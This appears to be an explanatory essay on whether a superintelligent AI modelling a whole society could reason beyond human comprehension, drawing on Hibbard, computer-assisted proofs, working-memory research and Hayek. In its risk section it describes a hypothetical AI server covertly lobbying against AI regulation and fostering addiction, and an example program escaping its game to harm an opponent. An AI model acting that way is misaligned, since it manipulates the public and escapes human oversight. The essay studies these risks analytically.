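# Whether an AI that observes a whole society could reason in ways no human can follow

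## The claim and where it comes from

Superintelligence is the usual name for a system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain. One ability that some writers expect of such a system is a grasp of whole societies. People study societies too, but mostly through summaries: a census, a price index, an opinion poll. A machine in constant contact with everyone could work from the dealings themselves, that is, from who talks to whom, who owes whom money and who copies whose opinions. The claim is that its reasoning about all this would have no human counterpart, and that no person could follow it. (To follow a piece of reasoning is to grasp why its steps lead to its conclusion, which is more than predicting the conclusion or checking that it is right.)

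Predicting how a bank run will start is an example of the reasoning in question. One depositor hears a rumour and withdraws her savings. A neighbour sees the queue and joins it, and a shopkeeper stops taking the bank's cheques. A chain like this, in which each person's act changes what others do, is called a cascade. Economists can explain bank runs in general, but they cannot tell which depositor's phone call on a given day will start one. If an AI could do so by tracking several million people at once, its reasoning might run to millions of steps, each about a particular person. Whether an AI could make such a prediction is a separate question from whether people could understand any of its reasoning.

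### Hibbard's machine

The idea goes back at least to Bill Hibbard. Muehlhauser introduces him in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* as an emeritus senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a running list of his writings, Hibbard says a three-page column from February 2001 was his first publication about intelligent machines and defines his basic position.

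In his column *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) started from the size of human groups. Many biologists, he wrote, think larger brains helped early hominids by letting them keep up social ties with 150 to 200 others. He saw no such limit for computers. He expected the internet to reach into every significant manufactured object, and machine intelligence to grow in the servers behind those objects, in constant contact with everyone. He applied Metcalfe's law, the rule of thumb that a network's value rises with the square of the number of people on it, and concluded that these servers would tend towards monopoly, forming one very large mind or a few working closely together.

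The distinguishing mark of such a mind, for Hibbard, would be that it could grasp what a vast number of people were thinking, and how they were dealing with one another, "in a single one of its thoughts". People would understand it about as well as their pets understand them. It would have exact answers to social questions that humans can only estimate with statistics. Hibbard expected it to solve social problems better than any army of social workers and to be a nearly infallible stock market investor, though he added that its existence would help make the market disappear.

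Hibbard's claim is more a prediction than an argument. He did not describe what the single thought would consist of or explain why the machine could not summarize it for people. He used a comparison with pets to show how wide the gap would be, but the comparison gives no reason to expect such a gap.

Seven years later, in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, Hibbard (2008) built on the observation about group size by proposing to measure a mind by the number of people it can know well. He pointed out that anyone can understand such a count, whereas nobody knows what a machine IQ of a million would mean. He put the number at about 200 for humans and expected it to reach billions for large servers eventually. He thought the necessary data was already accumulating in the search histories that Google kept on hundreds of millions of users. A mind that knew billions of people would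 not need population statistics, because it would know the political and economic behaviour of almost everyone in detail.

Hibbard granted that no single number captures intelligence, but offered this count of people as relevant to power in the human world. If anything, it understates the difference he had in mind because it leaves out the relations between people. There are 19,900 possible pairs among 200 people and about 32 billion billion among eight billion people. Nearly all of those pairs never meet, but a cascade can run through any that do.

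In the 2008 paper, Hibbard also warned that a conversation between two superintelligent minds about large-scale social interactions would be meaningless to an ordinary listener, much as adult conversation is to a young child, but with a far larger gap. Ordinary people would have little part in economic and political discussion. If the superintelligent minds had motives like those of present-day humans, he argued, they would exclude everyone else from important decisions, "just as adults exclude children now". His remedy addresses those motives but leaves the gap in understanding. He proposed that society permit greater-than-human intelligence only to minds that value the long-term life satisfaction of everybody else, and he meant this to apply to enhanced humans as well as machines.

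*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) gives the fullest version of the claim. It opens by comparing a self-driving car with an imagined corporation named Omniscience. The car uses an internal picture of its surroundings, called an environment model, to predict the results of its actions. The model may include the fact that a stop sign is 9.31 metres away, a distance no passenger knows so exactly. But the car's model is a small part of the passenger's, because she could drive the car herself and also knows about the office where she spends the rest of her day, which the car has no information about. Engineers designed most of the car's model, so they can also build in detailed safeguards, such as waiting for a cyclist before turning right.

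Omniscience gives everyone an electronic companion, and a central AI server runs all of them. From their conversations with people, the server learns a model of human society, including friendships, business relations and who influences whom. The model can predict which ideas and products will spread by word of mouth. Nobody designed the model, and in Hibbard's view nobody could have. He compared understanding it to finding the square root of a billion-digit number in one's head, and wrote that a human brain has too few neurons to do either.

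Hibbard's comparison proves less than he needs. A person who learns the pencil-and-paper method for square roots can come to see why it works, and it works for the same reason whether the number has four digits or a billion, even though no human mind could carry out the billion-digit calculation. If the social model were like that, with a short method and a very long calculation, people could follow its reasoning without being able to run it. Hibbard needs the model to be a long calculation with no short method behind it, and counting neurons does not show that a model of society must be like this.

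### Which kind of superintelligence this is

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms. According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 5*, which summarizes the chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* adds that the whole must vastly outstrip any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind but, in the words of EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent". It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do, just as people can do work that other animals cannot.

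Hibbard's machine combines speed, collective organization and quality of thought. It needs enormous speed to hold billions of conversations at once. It looks collective because many servers share the work, although he described one mind spread across them rather than a group of lesser minds. The claim depends mainly on quality. A human who was only faster would still consider the relations between people a few at a time, while the machine's single thought containing all of them is supposed to have no human counterpart.

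Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) reports a November 2025 Harvard talk in which the Microsoft economist E. Glen Weyl argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system. He contrasted this with the common picture of a machine that ingests information and then acts on its own. In Weyl's sense of the word, people have long lived inside a system more intelligent than any individual. A market price, for instance, reflects more dealings than any trader could review. The new element in Hibbard's scenario would be a single party that can see the whole system and act on it.

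### The argument in four premises

Hibbard never laid the case out step by step. It needs four premises:

1. A system could take in the interactions of a whole population.
2. This would let it predict or steer what summaries miss.
3. The reasoning that does so has no version short enough for a person.
4. Time, tools and helpers would not close the gap.

The conclusion is that no human could follow the system's reasoning about society.

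Hibbard based the idea that a system could take in everyone's dealings on forecasts about products: networked objects in 2001, search histories in 2008, and talking companions in 2014. These forecasts give stronger reason to expect a great deal of data than to expect all of it, since people also do things out of reach of any device.

Hibbard (2005), in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, repeated that knowing everyone well would give a machine great power to predict and manipulate economics and politics. But he warned in the same essay that instability limits the prediction of complex systems such as the weather, however powerful the computers. He added that minds are especially unpredictable because they make predictions themselves, and that more intelligence makes this worse. This is hard to reconcile with the nearly infallible investor he described in 2001. Hibbard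 raised the point to urge scepticism about any forecast of life after superintelligence, including his own, but it applies equally to what the machine could foresee. A reader who takes the warning seriously can grant every other premise and still doubt that the machine's reasoning would matter, because reasoning about events that nobody can predict would be useless, however long and impossible to follow.

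Most of the disagreement will probably be about whether the AI's reasoning has a short version. If it does, the AI or a second system could write it down for people to read. Hibbard's main support here was the square root comparison, which doesn't settle whether a short version exists.

Hibbard said even less about time, tools and helpers. A team of specialists with good software and twenty years might still be able to follow a very long argument. He came closest to ruling this out in a later chapter of the 2014 book, where he predicted that the most intelligent minds would use languages that average minds can never learn, again for lack of neurons. He also didn't think the gap was permanent for everybody. In the 2001 column he described human minds expanding into machine brains, and in 2008 he expected greatly enlarged mental abilities to let people know more people and understand the world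 more deeply. So the conclusion he would have accepted applies to people with the brains they have now.

### From a gap in understanding to a risk

An AI's reasoning becomes a risk when nobody can follow it, because people can then only trust the system or refuse it. The risk does not arise merely because most people cannot follow the reasoning. Most patients could not explain why a prescribed drug works, but they get by because a pharmacologist could.

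Hibbard illustrated the step with the chief executive of Omniscience. The owner of an ordinary tool understands what it does and decides how to use it. The executive can't direct the server this way, because the executive would not understand the options it presented, and so tells it to maximise profits. Seeing the danger in that, the executive adds that it must not harm anyone. The server asks whether harm includes driving a hard bargain, selling people things they don't really need, or lobbying the government. It points out that being generous to everyone would bankrupt the company, and asks whether that would harm the stockholders. To settle these trade-offs in detail, the executive would have to understand the social model, which the executive cannot do.

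An executive who switched the server off would give up the market to rivals who kept theirs running. Hibbard noted that when many financial trading firms use AI, the winners get rich and the losers go bankrupt, and that intense competition makes traders less likely to consider the ethics of their systems.

The step from "cannot follow" to "can only trust or refuse" assumes that people can judge a system only through its reasoning. Hibbard proposed another way, which was to run an AI inside a simulated world and, once the simulation finished, have its designers inspect the future it had produced, panning and zooming as on a digital map. They would see a future that the AI predicts will best serve its goal, and so the consequences of what they had built. Hibbard stressed that this would not be an accurate forecast. Designers who disliked that future would have a reason to reject the design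 without having followed the AI's reasoning. However, the proposal depends on the simulated society being close enough to the real one, and the learned model behind that simulated society is of the same sort that people could not understand in the first place.

### Two claims it is easily confused with

The claim that a machine could reason in ways no human can follow does not depend on the machine being conscious. The four premises concern what a system takes in, what it can predict, how long its reasoning is, and what would help a person follow it. A system with no inner life could satisfy all of them, and proof that a machine was conscious would not help establish the conclusion. Hibbard linked the two ideas in 2001, when he wrote that the machine's higher level of consciousness would be defined by its ability to understand so many people at once. In 2008 and 2014 he made the same case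 from the number of people the machine would know and the size of its model.

A machine could be beyond human comprehension without being hostile. Hibbard's column recommends building machines whose primary emotion is unconditional love for all humans, and he expected those machines to be just as far beyond comprehension. In the Omniscience story, the executive who tells the server to maximise profits need not intend any harm. The server might still start a public movement against regulating AI, or encourage people to become addicted to it, and its actions might be too subtle for anyone to identify it as the source. A gap in understanding makes good and bad motives harder to tell apart from the outside. This is why Hibbard, in 2001, wanted machines to have no interests of their own. He expected their thoughts to be so incomprehensible that people could not sort out the effects of any conflict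 between the machines' interests and theirs.

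## What following a piece of reasoning requires, and how much a person can hold

People who say they can't follow an argument may mean quite different things. Suppose an accountant tells a client that she owes £6,200 in tax. The client might be able to:

- predict the conclusion, because last year's bill was about the same
- check it, by entering her figures into the tax office's calculator
- survey every step, by reading each line of the accountant's working
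- grasp why it holds, by seeing that the sale of a flat caused most of the bill and that she would have owed far less without it
- form its concepts, which means knowing, or being able to learn, what a capital gain is

Following a piece of reasoning, in the strict sense, means grasping why its conclusion holds. Someone who lacks another ability on the list can easily seem to lack this one. The client could read every line of the working without noticing that the flat was responsible, or confirm the total with the calculator without opening the working.

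### Losing to a chess program

A novice who plays a strong chess program cannot predict its next move. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on Arbital, a website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to write, explains why. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves.

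But the novice knows how every piece moves. She can check that the program is playing legally, recognise checkmate, and predict with great confidence that she will lose. After the game, a coach could explain many of the moves that surprised her.

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if an observer cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind. This is usually because the agent is smarter than the observer. Arbital adds that a less capable system can also be uncontainable if it searches among options that people find hard to handle. In a small enough domain, even a more capable system can be containable. For example, a perfect noughts-and-crosses player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. This holds only if the program cannot act outside the game. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a program that turns its transistors into a radio, gets onto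 the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

Hibbard's machine, with billions of people to influence, would surely be uncontainable, meaning that people could not list in advance everything it might do. They might still understand the plan it chose once they saw it.

### An air conditioner in the 11th century

In Yudkowsky's strong form of uncontainability, the agent knows facts that the observer does not, and so can use strategies that the observer would not recognise as good even if she saw them beforehand. Arbital gives the example of someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. She would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but she would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because she would not know the facts that make it work, such as that a gas cools when it expands.

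The example works only if nobody runs the air conditioner for her and nobody explains it. If someone ran it, she could check that the room got colder without knowing why. If someone explained it, she could probably learn, since people with the same kind of brain learn it now. Her difficulty with the sketch comes from the limited knowledge of her century. It is harder to say whether a kind of mind could be unable to form a concept however long it tried, a condition that the philosopher Colin McGinn calls cognitive closure. The physicist David Deutsch thinks humans have no such limit.

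### The 200-terabyte proof

People cannot follow some reasoning even though it uses only concepts a schoolchild knows. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the two smaller numbers add up to the square of the largest. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour.

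Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that the positive whole numbers cannot be coloured red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²) is all one colour. A valid colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for the numbers up to 7,825. A computer can check a proposed colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 in a second. Proving that none exists up to 7,825 requires ruling out every possible colouring, and there are more than 10 to the power of 2,300 of them (Lamb, *Maths proof smashes size record*, 2016).

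The three computer scientists treated each number as a statement that is either true (red) or false (blue). They required each triple to contain at least one red number and at least one blue. They simplified the problem to 3,745 numbers and had a program split it into a million cases, each fixing the colours of 12 to 49 numbers. A second program then showed that none of the cases allowed a valid colouring. The job took about two days on 800 processors.

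The full record of the proof's steps is almost 200 terabytes. A person reading 25 characters a second, without sleep, would need about 250,000 years to finish it. Heule and colleagues released a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can rebuild the proof in about 13,000 hours of processor time and check it in another 16,000. The checking program confirms that each step obeys a fixed rule. People can inspect some of the software by hand, including the 19 lines of code that translated the original problem.

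People can check the conclusion with a machine's help, but they cannot take in all the steps themselves. Heule and colleagues wrote that, from a human point of view, proofs of this type are "a giant heap of random information". Kullmann told Lamb that the solution did not give an underlying reason why the colouring is impossible.

A reader can still understand part of the proof. In every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour, while 625 and 7,800 share the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so whichever colour 7,825 takes, it completes a triple of that colour. Anyone who accepts that those four numbers must have those colours can follow this last step. It is harder to understand why they must, because the proof establishes this only by checking a mass of cases.

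An AI's reasoning about a bank run might be similar. It could consist of ten million steps like "this depositor will withdraw her money because her brother has withdrawn his." A person could read any one step and find it sensible, yet have no idea why this bank failed and the one across the road did not.

Even if nobody can read one proof of a theorem, a readable proof may still exist. Heule and colleagues asked whether their own theorem has one and left the question open. Lamb mentions a 2014 computer proof, 13 gigabytes long, of a special case of the Erdős discrepancy problem. A year later, the mathematician Terence Tao solved the general problem with a proof based on theory.

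Even a short proof can be hard for people to think of. Aaronson's *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* describes a 1996 computer proof that settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra. The proof was half a page long and people could check every line, but it used substitutions so strange that no human had found them in 60 years.

### Surveyability and opacity

Philosophers were arguing about unreadable proofs long before 2016. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They assumed that some map needs five colours and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of more than a thousand arrangements of regions, each of which leads to a contradiction. The arrangements required so much calculation that, as Appel and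 Haken wrote, nobody can check the proof without a computer.

*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) summarises the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko's 1979 conclusions about the four-colour proof. Tymoczko held that traditional proofs are convincing, can be put in formal terms, and are surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can definitively check them by hand. The four-colour proof is not surveyable, and people believe it partly because experience with machines has led them to trust the computer. He concluded that something like an experiment had entered mathematics, and with it the possibility of experimental error.

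The philosopher Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. Most people cannot follow a good mathematician's hardest work, but it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and Teller thought the same would be true if no mathematician could follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected that calculation relies on experience even when people do it with a pencil, so the computer had introduced nothing new. Secco and Pereira report Appel's recollection that, at an early talk about the result, listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation was correct.

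Tymoczko used "survey" loosely. Sometimes he seems to have meant taking in a proof at a glance, and sometimes going through it step by step. Secco and Pereira suggest using O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between verifying each step (local surveyability) and grasping that the steps together are enough to prove the theorem (global surveyability). A mathematician who can't do the calculations in the four-colour proof can still understand its plan, and so why it would work if the reported results were correct.

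The mathematician William Thurston thought the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had little to do with whether the theorem was true. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he wrote that it reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". Later history supports him to some extent. Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, set out to write the entire proof in a formal language so that another program could check it. That addresses doubts about correctness, but a proof written for a machine to check isn't necessarily easier for a person to understand.

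Outside mathematics, philosophers usually discuss this problem as opacity. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its elements that matter for knowledge. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Humphreys thought that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to people, because no human can examine and justify every step of the computation. In these terms, Hibbard predicted a machine whose model of society would be essentially opaque to unenhanced humans. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that a process can be more or less opaque.

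Humphreys's definition concerns what a person knows about the steps. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argued that a person could know every step and still not understand. He imagined a super-scientist named Susan who knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has checked each one. Susan may know that a variable was larger than 0.8 at one step and larger than 1 at the next without seeing that the earlier value was the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to work out what would have happened if one computation had gone differently.

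Beisbart borrowed a test of understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why a conclusion holds can, among other things, work out how it would change if the facts behind it were slightly different. He applied this to a climate model that predicted an average sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can know in outline why the model gave that figure. It started from certain conditions and contained certain equations, which the program solved well enough. But it is extremely difficult to say how the figure would change if the equations for clouds were different.

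The same test would work for a machine that predicts a bank run. A person who follows the prediction can say whether the run would still happen if the shopkeeper kept taking the bank's cheques, while someone who has only checked it would have to run the machine again.

### The limits of the unaided mind

Hibbard argued from the number of neurons in the brain. Psychologists have measured more directly how much a person can think about at once. Working memory is their term for the ability to hold information in mind and work with it.

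In one common test, a few coloured squares appear briefly on a screen and then vanish. The squares come back, one of them marked, and the person must say whether the marked square has changed colour. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, explain how the psychologist Nelson Cowan turns the answers into a number. If a person can remember *k* of *N* squares, she knows the answer when the marked square is one of the *k* and has to guess when it is not. It follows that

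*k* = *N* × (*H* + *C* − 1)

where *H* is the share of changed squares that she reports as changed, and *C* is the share of unchanged squares that she reports as unchanged. Someone who sees eight squares and is right 75% of the time in both cases has a capacity of 8 × (0.75 + 0.75 − 1), or four squares.

Young adults often score between three and four on the coloured-squares test, though some experiments have found averages above five. Cowan reviewed a wide range of other evidence and also arrived at about four. Juan Pascual-Leone, who developed a rival theory, puts the adult limit nearer seven. Morra and colleagues gave people tests from both theories and concluded that the tests measure the same capacity, though Pascual-Leone's gives an estimate about one unit higher. They suggested that people use one unit to carry out the procedure of the coloured-squares test, and that Cowan's count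 leaves this unit out.

How much a person can hold also depends on the type of material. According to findings collected in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, people can recall about eight digits or six words, but only one or two shaded cubes.

People hold information in mind as chunks, and one chunk can contain a lot. The letters IBM, for example, are a single chunk to anyone who knows the company. In *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026) ask how such a small capacity can support language and complicated problem-solving. They suggest that working memory holds pointers, each leading to a group of items stored elsewhere in memory, so that a person can keep track of the group without holding all its contents.

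Chunking hides the parts of a concept, and some reasoning needs those parts. *Planning Following Stroke* uses the example of speed, which is distance divided by time. A driver can treat speed as one thing, the position of a needle on a dial, which is enough to keep to a speed limit. To work out how speed changes if the same trip takes longer, she has to consider distance and time separately.

A working memory of four chunks therefore limits how many things a person can relate to one another in a single thought, which is the kind of limit Hibbard expected his machine to escape. It doesn't limit how long an argument people can follow, since mathematicians get through very long proofs by taking a little at a time and naming the results.

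*How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues, 2005) tested this limit. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with the kind of graph used. Each problem showed bar charts of invented data on an everyday topic, and the participant had to complete a description so that it matched the charts.

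The charts showed interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. In a two-way interaction, for example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. In a three-way interaction, a third variable, such as whether the cakes have icing, changes how much stronger the preference is for carrot cake. Reading such a pattern correctly requires considering the variables together.

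People normally cope with complexity by grouping things. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) gives the example of a baker who thinks of adding all the eggs rather than each egg separately. The researchers used unfamiliar problems to prevent such grouping. They also tried to avoid making harder problems longer to read, for example by comparing one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that used the same number of bars.

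Halford and colleagues found that participants were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way interactions, and did no better than chance with five-way interactions. One participant said, "I kept losing information." According to the University of Queensland (2005), another said that "everything fell apart" at four variables and they had to go back. The researchers concluded that people can process about four related variables at most.

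The experiment tested only thirty people on one type of puzzle, so it is limited evidence for a limit on human thought in general, though the result fits well with the memory research. The experiment is the best evidence for something like Hibbard's view. If an event in society depended on forty variables that all affected one another, and nobody could group them, no unaided person could take in the pattern at once. The experiment doesn't show that society contains such patterns. It also measured what people can do quickly with an unfamiliar problem, and an economist with a month and a statistics program is in a better position.

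Some mistakes about society come from faulty reasoning rather than from having too many variables to track. *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* (2009), by Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and John Sterman, describes one. The researchers showed people a graph of how many shoppers entered and left a department store each minute, and asked when the store was fullest. The answer is the moment when departures overtake arrivals. Most participants could read the graph, but fewer than half found that moment. A common wrong answer was the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. Anyone can keep track of two lines on a graph, and the researchers blamed the mistake on a bad rule of thumb, that a total rises and falls along with the flow into it. People can learn to avoid this error from a teacher with no more mental capacity than they have.

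Hibbard's limit of 150 to 200 social ties is close to Dunbar's number. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared brain size with group size across primates, extrapolated to humans, and estimated a natural group size of about 148 people. Dunbar has since defended the figure with evidence on the sizes of hunter-gatherer communities and personal networks. Patrik Lindenfors, Andreas Wartel and Johan Lind repeated the primate calculation in *"Dunbar's number" deconstructed* (2021) with newer data and methods. Their average estimates ranged from 16 to 109 depending on the method, with 95% confidence intervals as wide as 4 to 520, and they concluded that naming any single number is futile.

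Even if Dunbar is right, his number is a limit on how many relationships a person can keep up. Historians and tax inspectors reason about far more people than they know. A machine that observed eight billion people, rather than 200 acquaintances, would be much better informed than any person, but that is weak evidence that people couldn't understand its conclusions.

### Extending the mind

The experiments tested people working largely without tools or help. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) reply to the new mysterians, philosophers such as McGinn who hold that some problems will always be beyond human minds. They think that arguments from the limits of a single, isolated brain miss the point. Their reply applies equally to Hibbard's neuron count.

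Some critics of the mysterians argue that they confuse representational access with imaginative understanding. People have representational access to a part of the world if they can develop an accurate theory of it, and imaginative understanding if they also find the theory intuitive. Mathematicians can work out the number of edges of a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, although they probably can't picture one. Satellite navigation depends on the theory of curved space-time, which nobody imagines as easily as a falling apple. Quantum mechanics gives extremely accurate predictions, yet the physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it.

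A person can follow an argument without being able to picture its subject. A physicist can work out how a satellite's clock would behave in a higher orbit, and so pass Hills's test for that result, even if she can't visualise curved spacetime. If an AI's theory of society were merely strange, people might follow it as they follow relativity.

Boudry and colleagues then list ways people have got past the limits of their brains. Writing gave them a larger memory. Instruments make ultraviolet light visible, and computers let people model the climate. Metaphors help people imagine things, and one metaphor can build on another. For example, Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, which Isaac Newton had made easier to understand by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain top. With years of practice, physicists develop a feel for quantum results and can often tell that an answer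 is wrong before finding the mistake.

Boudry and colleagues also imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors notice that human brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since. Nobody knows what tools people will invent next, or how they will combine them, so anyone who says that a problem is permanently out of reach must show that no possible combination would help. Boudry and colleagues expect that if human inquiry does reach its limits, progress will slow gradually as each step takes more effort, rather than stop suddenly.

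This is a strong reply to anyone who claims to know that people could never understand a machine's reasoning, but a weaker reason to expect that they will. Boudry and colleagues accept that we may end up with some theories that nobody can grasp. Even if people could eventually understand the reasoning, slow progress could be enough to cause the trouble that Hibbard described. An explanation that takes twenty years to work out would come too late for the chief executive of Omniscience.

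Their main successes also rest on short equations. A student can copy out the basic equations of relativity and quantum mechanics and spend years getting used to them. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples contains nothing that short for her to learn from. Climate models are a mixed example, because they let scientists represent a climate that no one could model in their head, but do so through the long calculations that Humphreys and Beisbart call opaque.

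The remaining way to extend what a person can understand is to rely on other people. Boudry and colleagues suggest that no single scientist understands everything that went into the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists detected in 2012, but that the scientific community does. They agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that it is a prejudice to think only individuals can understand things. Humphreys saw a parallel between this division of work and computer simulation, but he thought simulations were opaque for a very different reason. In practice, no group of humans can reproduce a simulation's computations either.

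Dividing the work succeeds when each part produces a result that someone else can use without redoing that part. A statistician can use an engineer's figure for how often a detector misfires without knowing how the detector is wired. Halford and colleagues chose problems that can't be split up this way. If five people each knew about one variable in a five-way interaction, they would still need a person or a diagram to put the variables together.

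Suppose an AI predicts a bank run in a city, and its reasoning divides neatly by neighbourhood. A thousand analysts could each take one neighbourhood and write down why people there will withdraw their money. Together they would have a complete account of the prediction, but perhaps none of them would understand why the whole city would panic on Thursday. In that case, a finance minister deciding on Wednesday night whether to close the banks could question the analysts one by one, but she would have to take the overall conclusion on trust.

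## Whether a whole society can be observed

The thousand analysts in the bank-run example already knew what every depositor was doing. The argument's first premise is that a machine could learn as much about a whole population.

### People, pairs and ties

The world's 8.2 billion people form about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs, but far fewer pairs have any relationship. If each person keeps up 150 relationships, the total is 8.2 billion × 150 ÷ 2, or about 6 × 10¹¹. The figure of 150 is uncertain, but even with 1,000 relationships each, the total would be only about 4 × 10¹².

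A machine could easily store a list of the actual ties. At 100 bytes per tie, enough for two identity numbers and a short note on the relationship, the list would take up about 62 terabytes, less than a third of the size of the Pythagorean triples proof. The machine could leave out pairs of people who have never met and add a pair if they meet. Nearly all possible pairs are strangers, and listing every pair in the same format would fill more than 110 million hard drives of 30 terabytes each, which is out of practical reach.

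It could also store much of what people say to each other. If everyone spoke 15,000 words a day and each word took up six bytes, a transcript of all speech would grow by about 740 terabytes a day. A year of it would fill about 9,000 of the same hard drives.

Considering all of this at once is much harder than storing it. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the most text an AI model could take in at one time was then about a million tokens (words or parts of words), or a couple of thousand pages. One day of the imagined transcript would be more than 100 million times as long. A model can search a large store for the passages it needs, but this is different from understanding everyone in a single thought, as Hibbard imagines a machine doing.

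To observe a whole society, an AI would first have to get the records. This is simpler if everyone reports to one centre, because *n* people then need *n* links, whereas direct contact between everyone takes *n*(*n* − 1), counting each direction separately. The harder problem is that people may know things they never send over any link.

### Hayek's objection

In the 1930s, economists argued about whether a planning board could run an economy as well as markets do. Oskar Lange thought it could, by setting prices and adjusting them whenever goods ran short or piled up. Friedrich Hayek objected in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no such board could have the knowledge it needed.

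Hayek wrote that finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic if somebody knew every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences. But this knowledge exists only as scattered pieces, often incomplete or contradictory, in the minds of different people.

Much of a society's knowledge concerns what Hayek called the particular circumstances of time and place. His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half-empty, and an estate agent whose knowledge consists almost entirely of temporary opportunities. Hayek argued that this knowledge can't reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for a particular decision. Circumstances also change every day. When one supplier fails to deliver, another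 steps in, and there is no time to send the news to a board and wait for orders.

Hayek thought prices let people coordinate without anyone having to observe the whole society. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and manufacturers use less tin. Hardly any of them need to know why the price rose.

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) summarizes this argument and adds that the knowledge is often tacit, meaning that people can use it but have trouble putting it into words. The estate agent may sense that a buyer is about to back out without being able to say why.

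Some of the knowledge an observer would need may not exist yet. In *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), the economist James Buchanan argued that people find out what they will choose when they trade, so they have no finished set of preferences that a planner could read beforehand. He concluded that even an omniscient designer could not know a market's result in advance, unless people have no free will. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) reads Hayek as saying that markets discover new information, and perhaps produce it.

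Buchanan's conclusion seems too strong. A man's wife may know what he will order before he opens the menu, and he still chooses freely. But she can only predict his choice, because he hasn't made it yet. If people create some of the relevant facts by choosing, even a perfect record of the present will leave those facts out, and the machine will have to predict them.

Hayek's complaint about statistics hardly applies to a machine that works from individual records, and his point about the delay in reporting to a board hardly applies if the machine is in constant contact with everyone. The serious difficulties for Hibbard are the knowledge that people never express and the choices they have not yet made.

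### Why a faster computer is not an answer

People sometimes take Hayek to mean that planning requires too much arithmetic. It helps to distinguish where information is from where the computing happens, as Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026) do in *Computational foundations of the human world*. In an election, millions of voters hold the information about preferences, but a single commission counts the votes. In an idealised market, both the information and the computing are spread among buyers and sellers.

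A faster computer would help a planning commission add up people's choices, but it couldn't add up choices that nobody had made. Hayek allowed that a single mind with all the information might conceivably reach the same solution as the price system, but he objected that economists who start from such a mind "assume the problem away".

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that optimists about AI planning often blur the difference between kinds of knowledge and treat whatever remains unsolved as an engineering detail.

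### What machines can now record

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the best reply to Hayek. They argue that AI is changing how much knowledge can be transferred. Scanning software has turned paper archives into searchable data. AI systems can learn some of the unspoken habits of skilled workers from transcripts and eye-tracking. They can also find patterns, such as those in fraud, that no person could list. Once, only a shopkeeper might have known that a customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but now Walmart's headquarters can learn such things from sales data.

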